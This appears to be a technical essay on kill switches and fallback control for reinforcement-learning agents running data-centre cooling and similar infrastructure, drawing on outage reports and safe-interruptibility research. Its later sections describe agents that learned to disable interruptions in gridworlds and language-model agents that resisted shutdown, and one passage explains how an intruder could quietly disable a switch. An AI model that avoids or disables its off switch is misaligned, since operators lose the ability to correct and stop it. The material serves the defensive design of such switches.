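Google Cloud (2026) reports that in July 2026 a three-millisecond voltage drop reached a data centre that hosts its services. The chillers kept their power, but the controller that managed them went offline and did not signal the water pumps to restart. Without water flowing, the chillers shut down. The backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work. About two hours after the fault, the hall reached 44 °C and crossed the safe limit for its machines. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual mode, and the cooling fully recovered 4 hours and 41 minutes after the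 fault. Services were down or disrupted for nearly 15 hours.

The report mentions no RL agent, but a kill switch that removed an agent without putting another controller in charge could leave the pumps in the same condition. Reassuringly, the manual mode worked while the automatic controller did not. The facility's staff also gave the chiller controllers their own small battery supply so that a brief voltage drop would not take them offline again.

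Cutting power may still be the only choice, but it can be slow to undo. In June 2026, a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of Google's networking equipment there. Google Cloud was reporting slow connections across several Indian cities by 10 June, and normal service returned only on 26 June, once the site was safe to enter and engineers had added capacity elsewhere.

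### Handing over to the fallback

Suppose that an agent controls the opening of a hall's chilled-water valve directly. It is holding the room at 24 °C with the valve 40% open. The fallback is an older controller that normally keeps the room at 20 °C and calculates the valve opening, in per cent, as

K(T − S) + A

Here T is the room temperature, S is the target, and K is 10 percentage points per degree. A is the accumulated correction, which rises slowly while the room is warmer than the target. The controller limits both A and the final opening to 100%.

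When the agent crashes, the valve stays at its last position, 40%. This is usually better than closing it or opening it fully, because 40% was right a moment ago. It remains right only while the weather, the computers' heat output and the chillers stay the same. If a chiller failed and the room warmed by 1 °C a minute, the room would pass 27 °C after three minutes. The valve can therefore safely hold its last position for the 40 seconds until the heartbeat expires, but not for five minutes.

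The fallback then takes over. If it started with its usual target of 20 °C, the first term alone would be 10 × 4, or 40%. If the controller had also been calculating in the background, A would have risen the whole time, because the agent kept the room warmer than 20 °C. A might well have reached 100%, in which case the valve would jump from 40% to fully open. That could lower the water pressure in other halls and make several chillers start at once.

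Engineers avoid the jump with bumpless transfer, which gives the fallback new starting values at the moment of handover. They set S to the current temperature, 24 °C, and A to the current valve opening, 40%. The formula then gives 10 × 0 + 40 = 40%, so the valve does not move.

The target can now return to 20 °C in small steps. With a ramp limit of 0.5 °C every five minutes, this takes 40 minutes, and the first step moves the valve by only five percentage points. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial of heating control in homes, notes that limiting how fast commands change can also reduce wear. But if any thermometer reads above 25 °C, the controller should skip the ramp and open the valve fully.

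Even when all this works, the hall can overheat if the agent has left it in a state that the fallback cannot maintain. Suppose the agent has learned to run the hall at 25.5 °C on one chiller by adjusting the fans and the water flow together every few minutes. The fallback controls only the valve. Without the agent's fan adjustments, one chiller removes slightly too little heat, and the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute. It reaches 27 °C after seven and a half minutes, but a second chiller takes ten minutes to start.

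To prevent this, the agent has to leave enough margin at all times:

L − T ≥ r × t

L is the temperature limit, r is how fast the room warms under the fallback, and t is how long the fallback needs to restore enough cooling. In this example, r × t is 0.2 × 10, or 2 °C, so the agent must keep the room at or below 25 °C whenever only one chiller is running. A shield can enforce this rule, much as the shields in the microgrid study kept the generators in an order that the old controller could manage. The margin reduces the agent's savings.

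The fallback also has to stay up to date. If staff add a hundred servers to the hall and retrain only the agent, the old controller may no longer be able to cool the hall from every starting point. The fallback and everything it relies on also need spare capacity. When a British data centre lost power in October 2026, Google's services there moved to other sites, and the extra load caused delays and errors across the wider region, according to Google Cloud (2026).

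### Confirming the stop and letting the agent back in

The questions that Feldgoise and colleagues want answered before anyone orders a stop include how to check that it has worked. Evidence from the equipment is better than a light on the agent's own screen, which is unreliable because the agent's software may be what has failed. The local controller can report which input its selector is using, and a meter on the valve can show that the valve's movements follow the fallback's commands.

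Staff should also check for delayed commands, since any the agent sent through a message queue may arrive minutes after the program has ended. A controller can reject any command more than a few seconds old, or any command from the agent's account while the stop is active. In the cooling example, an operator might confirm the stop once the fallback has controlled the valve for ten minutes and no temperature reading has moved towards its limit during that time.

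Releasing the switch should not restart the agent. The Machinery Regulation applies this rule to emergency stops. Releasing the device may only permit a restart, which then requires a separate, deliberate action. Without this rule, a technician who resets a button to check whether it is jammed could put a faulty policy back in control.

Before the agent resumes control, engineers need to know why it stopped and correct the cause. The agent can then run in shadow mode for a few hours. The transfer back to the agent also needs to be bumpless. If the fallback has cooled the room to 20 °C and the agent immediately sets the target to 24 °C, the same ramp limit should apply. An agent that keeps learning may also learn to avoid being interrupted, and a selector cannot solve that problem.

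### Two kill switches that failed to end an outage cleanly

Hardly any emergency uses of kill switches for RL agents have been publicly documented. Large internet companies use similar switches to disable faulty software. Two of their outages, neither of which involved an RL agent, tested those switches severely.

Google Cloud's kill switch worked but was slow during an outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. A change to Google's usage rules contained blank fields, and copies reached every region within seconds. The program that checks whether requests are allowed could not handle the blanks, so it kept crashing and restarting. Google had released the faulty code two weeks earlier with a "red button" to turn it off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but did not have the red button ready until about 25 minutes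 in and did not finish deploying it until about 40.

Stopping the faulty code did not end the outage everywhere. In some larger regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports more than two and a half hours of failures at services including Spotify and Fitbit, which fits Google's account.

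The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, a simple remedy for this kind of crowding. Each copy waits a random time before retrying, and the range of possible waits doubles after each failure. If 1,000 copies query a database in the same second, they may overload it. If they spread their requests over 100 seconds, the database receives about ten a second. Operators of cooling plants can use the same method so that fifty halls that lose their agents at the same time don't all start a chiller in the same minute.

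Google froze changes to the program and promised to make it let requests through if one of its checks failed. It also promised to spread data changes gradually, with time to detect problems, and to keep new code in critical programs switched off at first. It would audit its systems for randomised backoff and keep its monitoring and public updates working during an outage of its own cloud. This outage had taken down the status service, so the first public report appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

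On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Engineers were changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, and an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Because the tool had no effect on customers, staff turned it off with a kill switch that disables firewall rules across the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff had used this switch successfully several times before and followed the written procedure.

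Cloudflare's engineers had never used the kill switch on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a later line of code tried to use results that the skipped rules had never produced. The error affected customers who used an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of rules. Their websites, which accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served, returned errors until engineers reversed the change 25 minutes later.

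The bug had been in the code for years, and a single trial on one test server could have revealed it. The change was not urgent, so staff did not need to deploy it everywhere at once. Past success was weak evidence because every earlier use had involved other kinds of rule.

Cloudflare acknowledges in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own security systems also kept staff from tools they needed, both in this outage and in a longer one in November. Some internal systems depended on services that had failed. Cloudflare later built backup ways to log in to 18 key services and practised using them in a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, with automatic monitoring and reversal.

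Cloudflare also reviewed what each critical product does when it receives data it cannot use. Where possible, the product keeps the last settings that worked, which the company calls failing stale. Otherwise it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, depending on which is less harmful. A plant's engineers have nearly the same options when an agent stops sending commands. They can hold its last command, run the equipment under simpler control, or shut the equipment down.

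A faster red button would have shortened Google's outage, but a slower killswitch would have limited Cloudflare's. The sensible compromise is to try each kind of stop on a small part of the system during ordinary work and keep the fast, system-wide version for emergencies.

### A routine for testing the switch

A broken switch looks the same as a working one until somebody uses it. Suppose a fault disables the switch once every ten years on average, and only a test can reveal it. With yearly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the switch is broken roughly 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%.

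These figures assume that each test covers everything the switch has to do, but Cloudflare's record shows how easily a gap can remain. The tests should therefore cover every trigger and every kind of action the agent can take. The table gives a possible routine for the data centre.

| When | Exercise | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| After every change to the agent or controller | Stop the agent in a simulator during each type of action | The fallback takes over every time |
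| Monthly | Remove the agent from one working hall for an hour, with a different trigger each time | Handover within 40 seconds, no thermometer above 25 °C |
| Every three months | Disconnect the agent's network and the main operator screen | Staff notice, stop the agent and confirm it from a separate display |
| Yearly | Remove the agent from every hall, a few at a time, then bring it back | The site's power supply stays within its limits throughout |

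The exercises start small and grow, so that a fault in the fallback shows up in one hall before it can affect fifty. Staff can hold the early ones on cool days, when they have more time to recover from a failed handover. They should then repeat these in summer, because a fallback that works in cool weather may fail in a heatwave.

The quarterly exercise tests whether the switch is independent of the system it stops. Engineers can prepare by listing everything the switch needs, including the network, the login service, the screen and the power supply, and marking whatever the agent or its server also uses. If the list shows that the operator's stop button sends its signal through the agent's server, they have found a fault without running a drill.

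The restart deserves as much practice as the stop, because much of Google's outage came after the red button had worked. After the overheating in the Netherlands, Google planned monthly emergency drills between its storage team and the data centre team. In the yearly exercise described above, staff would learn how many halls can restart their chillers at once and how long the whole site takes to return to normal.

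Drills also show how reliable the handover is. By the 3/n rule, 30 handovers without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. A single hall tested once a month would need two and a half years to complete 30. Trials that alternate controllers are much faster. Luo and colleagues changed controllers daily for three months, so control passed from the agent to the old rules about 45 times. If all 45 handovers went smoothly, the failure rate for planned handovers in ordinary weather is probably below 7%. Emergency handovers with a failed chiller could still fail far more often.

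### False trips and misuse

A switch that is easy to trigger will sometimes remove an agent that is working well. In the data centre, at half a kilowatt-hour per degree every five minutes, a day at 20 °C instead of 24 °C uses an extra 576 kWh. That costs about €115 at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, so the owner can afford a sensitive switch. On a power grid, the switch might remove an agent halfway through moving a substation's connections, and the half-finished arrangement could be worse than either the old or the new one. The fallback then needs instructions for completing or reversing the sequence.

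Safety instrumented systems often reduce false trips by comparing several sensors. Suppose each thermometer misses 1% of overheating events and falsely reads above the limit on one day in 1,000.

| Rule for removing the agent | Real events missed | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer reads high | 1% | 2.7 years |
| Either of two reads high | 0.01% | 1.4 years |
| Both of two read high | 2% | 2,700 years |
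| Any two of three read high | 0.03% | 900 years |

The two-out-of-three rule does well on both counts, and staff can take one thermometer out for repair without losing the protection. The figures assume that the thermometers fail independently. If a technician calibrates all three with the same faulty instrument, the 900-year figure no longer holds, which is a reason to buy different models and check them on different days.

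People can also press a button by accident. A European Commission document on machinery describes emergency stop devices with guards against unintended activation, mainly for mobile and construction machines. A guard is reasonable if an operator can still reach the button quickly.

Someone may also trigger the switch to do harm. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that kill switches built into AI chips could give hackers "a juicy target". The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) argues that such switches would make users worry about the US government shutting down their computers unilaterally. A utility could have the same worry about a foreign vendor that can stop its agent remotely.

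Such an attack does little damage if the switch can only hand control to a working fallback. An intruder who switched off the agent controlling the cooling on the hottest day would then only waste some electricity, but could destroy the hall's computers if the switch cut power to the chillers. Repeated trips could still wear out equipment by starting and stopping it, so after two trips in an hour the controller might keep the agent off until a person has investigated the cause.

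Quietly disabling the switch would be a more dangerous attack, because nobody would find out until the next test or emergency. An intruder might raise the temperature limit to 40 °C or send false heartbeats on behalf of a crashed agent. The controller can require a cryptographic signature on each heartbeat and keep its limits in hardware that nobody can change over the network. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts and requires machines to record any intervention in their software.

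Permissions should make the switch easier to use than to weaken. One operator is enough to stop the agent, but changing a limit, bypassing a sensor or returning the agent to control should take two people.

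## Whether a learning agent will accept being stopped

Signatures and two-person rules protect a switch from intruders and careless staff. An agent that keeps learning after installation poses a different problem, because it also learns from every stop. If stops reduce its reward, training can steer the agent away from whatever tends to cause them. This can happen even if the agent has no concept of a switch, because training only needs some actions to have led to less reward than others.

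### How interruptions distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or get a higher reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going out, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner considers the outside work more important.

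The same could happen in a data centre. Suppose technicians service one hall's pumps only on cool mornings and control its cooling manually while they work, which uses more energy. An agent that learns from those hours may wrongly learn that its energy-saving settings don't work on cool mornings.

An agent could learn something useful from some stops, for example when a technician intervenes because the hall is about to overheat. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the agent can learn about overheating from the penalty and doesn't need to learn from the stop. Real rewards are incomplete, so an agent that doesn't learn from stops will keep proposing a harmful action that its reward doesn't penalise, until engineers correct the reward. The repeated overrides are a nuisance, but recording them in the log makes the fault easy to find.

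### What "safely interruptible" means

The 2016 definition describes an interruption with three elements. I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy imposed on the agent during it, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys. The agent then acts according to

θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

where π is its own policy, the one it is learning. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the imposed policy nine times out of ten.

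An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption trigger I and interruption policy π_INT, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy π still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such an agent eventually chooses its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The definition concerns the long run, so it guarantees nothing about how an agent behaves after, say, a hundred overrides.

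The proofs require a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and a suitably shrinking learning rate. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, so θ has to start below 1. If an operator always took over in one state, the agent would never learn what its other actions do there.

One schedule that meets the conditions of the proofs is θ = 1 − 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, or nine and a half years of the cooling agent's decisions, θ is about 0.93, so the agent would still ignore one stop in 14.

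No plant could accept this from an emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Faster ones may work in practice. A plant can also make its switch work every time and let the agent explore the interrupted states in a simulator, though it then loses part of the mathematical guarantee.

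### Sarsa and Q-learning

Two common learning algorithms respond differently to overrides. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route B is worth 6. Route A leads to a state where finishing the job is worth 10, but an operator overrides the agent there half the time and imposes a stop worth 0. There are no other rewards and no discounting.

Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, Sarsa changes the estimate by

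α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where a′ is the next action actually taken, including any that the operator imposed. For route A, the next action is worth 10 half the time and 0 half the time, so the estimate settles around 5. That is less than 6, and the agent switches to B. If the estimate starts at 10 and α is 0.1, its average after n trips is 5 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 6 on the 16th trip.

Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with the value of the best action available in the next state. Finishing the job is worth 10 whether or not the operator allows it, so the estimate for A stays at 10 and the agent keeps choosing A. Because this estimate does not account for the overrides, the agent earns 5 per trip on average while they continue, one less than it would on B. When the overrides end, it immediately earns 10 per trip, while the Sarsa agent stays on B until occasional exploration corrects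 its estimate for A.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under their conditions and that Sarsa is not. A small change, which they call "Safe Sarsa", makes Sarsa safely interruptible by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update, instead of the one the operator imposed.

The difference depends on the quantity the algorithm tries to maximise. Evolution strategies, for example, try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, which includes every loss from an override. Researchers used to explain the difference by whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or of another policy (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation is wrong, because the repaired Sarsa is still on-policy.

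| Algorithm | What it uses to value route A | Value of A | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | The next action taken, including overrides | 5 | B |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of each trip | 5 | B |
| Safe Sarsa | A next action drawn from the agent's own policy | 10 | A |
| Q-learning | The best next action available | 10 | A |

The values for Safe Sarsa and Q-learning also depend on the agent learning from the action the equipment carried out, not the one the agent proposed. When the operator replaces "finish" with "stop", the program has to record that "stop" earned 0. If it records that "finish" earned 0, finishing will appear to be worth only 5 on average, and even Q-learning will switch to B.

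In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural network agents in a small grid where the agent had a 50% chance of being interrupted on the way to its goal, but could disable the interruptions by taking a longer route. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, left the interruptions on, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly to increase reward, learned to disable them.

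Langlois and Everitt ran a version of this test with simpler agents, and the results matched the table above. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa usually left the off switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. But the agents that ignored overrides did worse in another test, where an agent could pick up a small reward that made its later movements unreliable. They took the reward because they also ignored the damage to their ability to act.

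A sticking valve in a plant could cause the same problem. If the agent learns only from the valve's actual positions, it won't learn that some of its commands fail. Langlois and Everitt's solution is for the program to record an operator's override as the action taken, but an equipment fault as a consequence of the agent's command.

The proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table, but many modern controllers use neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave networks as an open problem and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions lead to. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm that searches directly for a good policy could be repaired. Rainbow's result is encouraging, but it comes from one small gridworld.

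### The off-switch game

Q-learning can make an agent indifferent to being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better by letting a person control the off switch. In the game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both receive the action's value to the person if the robot acts, and 0 if it is switched off. The person knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

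Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot defers, a perfect overseer allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

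Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer wrongly blocks good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This equals 1, the value of acting immediately, when e is 6/13, or about 46%, so the robot should defer even to someone whose judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss.

That tolerance disappears quickly as the robot becomes more certain.

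| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

These percentages are the robot's own estimates. If it puts the probability at 99% when it is really 70%, it will act without asking unless the overseer is nearly perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options to choose from.

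The result holds only if the robot is maximising the person's payoff, the person knows what the action is worth, and asking does not reduce the payoff. In the 70% example, a review that lowers the payoff by 6 removes the whole benefit of a perfect overseer. The game covers only one decision, and the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about the action's value. The equal error rates are a simplification for this example; the paper instead assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It also represents the robot's uncertainty with a normal distribution, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes.

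*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows which system the code works on, and the user knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
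|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with the old system refuses, because running the code would have an average payoff of −1. A user with the new system agrees, and the average payoff is 2. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the overall average rises to 1.75. Bypassing even a perfectly rational user some of the time therefore gives a higher average payoff than always asking.

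An agent running a power grid may have thousands of readings that the operator lacks, while the operator knows where the repair crews are. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can safely have the final say if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. In some cases, however, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication means that the agent defers less under the best strategy.

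The game is a proposal for building agents that treat a stop as evidence about what people want. Its reassuring result does not apply to ordinary plant controllers, because their reward is fixed and a stop is just another event in their surroundings. If a person allowed the action at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 in the first example, less than the 1 from acting immediately.

### Moving an interrupted agent into a simulation

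*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the physical robot stops and a person can steer it by remote control. Meanwhile, the agent receives readings from a simulation of its surroundings, and its commands move a simulated robot. It continues to collect reward there, so it never learns to associate the button with lost reward.

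Returning the agent to reality is harder because the robot may now be far from its work. The software makes a non-learning copy of the agent to steer the real robot back. The original stays in the simulation until the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, then takes over again.

Riedl and Harrison tested this on a small grid, where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step in one cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from that cell. Each agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

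| Arrangement | Reward the agent received | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, but immediate return to reality | 9,758 | No |

The agent in the third row used Q-learning, which should be safely interruptible, but the button moved the robot while the agent lost reward. The interruption therefore acted as part of the environment and not as a recorded change of action. Disabling the button left the agent only 22 points below its score in a run without interruptions. The 9,967 points in the fourth row include reward from the simulation. The real robot spent 263 steps away from its cell, so its actual work was worth only about 7,100 points.

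The gradual return also mattered. With an immediate return, the agent left the button alone in the original grid, but after a small change to the layout and the rewards, it disabled the button every time.

The proposal's main weakness is that it needs a nearly perfect simulation. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation than in the real world, or to seek interruptions if it is easier. A chemical plant is harder to copy exactly than a grid of a few cells, and its simulation may be least accurate during the kind of fault that makes an operator press the button. Riedl and Harrison also offer no proof that the method always works, and they assume that the agent cannot inspect or change the software that redirects it.

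For most plants, it would be simpler to pause learning during an interruption and discard the data from it. But if operators take over whenever a chiller fails and engineers delete the whole hour, including the failure, the agent will learn that chillers never fail. Engineers should delete only the steps in which someone else was in control, and keep the step that led to the takeover.

### When several agents learn together

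Interrupting one agent can also change what its neighbours learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even on a snowy road.

In a plant, the equivalent is an agent that runs a hall so close to its limits that the operator hesitates to switch the hall to the fallback. Keeping enough margin for a safe handover also keeps the operator free to stop the agent.

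El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the 2016 definition with one for groups of agents, called dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires the agents to keep exploring every combination of state and action. It also requires that, given the current estimates, state and action, the probability of an interruption does not affect how an agent updates its estimates.

Q-learning meets this definition if every agent observes all the others' actions, but not if each agent observes only its own. Suppose two agents each choose setting 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if their settings match. If an operator often holds the second agent at 1, the first learns that setting 0 rarely earns the point, but it can't observe the cause.

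Recording every agent's actions quickly becomes impractical. With three possible actions in each of fifty data centre halls, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, combinations. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest telling every agent when any agent has been interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. They prove that this works, but it can waste a lot of data. If operators override each hall independently in 1% of steps, at least one hall is interrupted in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of steps. Engineers could reduce the waste by sending the signal only to halls that share equipment.

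### How far this matters for infrastructure

An agent can learn to avoid stops only if stops affect its training and its actions affect how likely stops are. A frozen controller that can neither observe nor affect its switch cannot learn this while in use. Riedl and Harrison's second case is consistent with this, since the agent had finished training before the interruptions began and accepted the loss. The agent at Yokkaichi, whose policy appears to be frozen, sets two valves and cannot affect the operators' means of stopping it.

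Freezing a policy also preserves whatever it has already learned. A buyer should therefore ask whether the training included overrides and how the supplier recorded them. The buyer should ask again whenever the supplier retrains the agent on the plant's logs, because they include every time an operator took over.

An agent that keeps learning may learn to avoid being stopped even if it cannot reach the switch. The cooling agent cannot touch the selector in the local controller, but operators are more likely to stop it when the temperature rises or the valves move strangely, so training may favour whatever leads to fewer stops. The agent might learn to move the valves more gently, which would be welcome, but it might also learn to hide a worn pump by working the others harder.

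How far ahead an agent plans also affects whether it will accept being stopped. Suppose a stop in one hour, or 12 steps, would cost the cooling agent 100 points. That loss counts as about 89 points now with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.02 with a factor of 0.5, which gives the agent almost no reason to prevent the stop. The agent in the commercial cooling trial looked only 15 minutes ahead, which limited what it could gain by avoiding a later handover, even though its team retrained it every day.

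Agents with broad access are a greater concern because they have many more ways to affect whether someone stops them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) summarises the theoretical argument that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may have a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may also have goals that favour accepting a stop, such as respecting people's preferences. Thorstad also recounts tests from 2025 and 2026 in which some language-model agents resisted shutdown during a task, though clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated this. These results justify caution about giving such an agent access to plant systems, but reveal very little about a valve controller.

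Penalising an agent for interfering with its switch does not fully solve the problem, because a penalty of 1,000 points stops working once the agent expects to gain more than 1,000 points by interfering. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers would have to give the stop command strict priority over every other goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down on request and neither prevents nor provokes the request. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions developed so far reduce performance considerably; the Q-learning agent's loss on route A is a small example.

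*The Law of Stop* concludes that a stop also needs protection outside the agent, through limited permissions and mechanisms that work without its cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. A selector in a local controller meets this description. It will disconnect even an agent that has learned to avoid stops, provided somebody decides to use it. The remaining risk is that the agent's behaviour gives operators fewer reasons to use the selector, or makes a stop more dangerous.

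Engineers can test for this before an agent learns on a live plant. They can train several pairs of identical copies on the digital twin, with simulated overrides for one copy in each pair, then give both copies the same readings and compare their choices. If the interrupted copies consistently choose differently, the overrides are changing the policy. The engineers should then correct the records or the algorithm, or freeze the policy before installing it.
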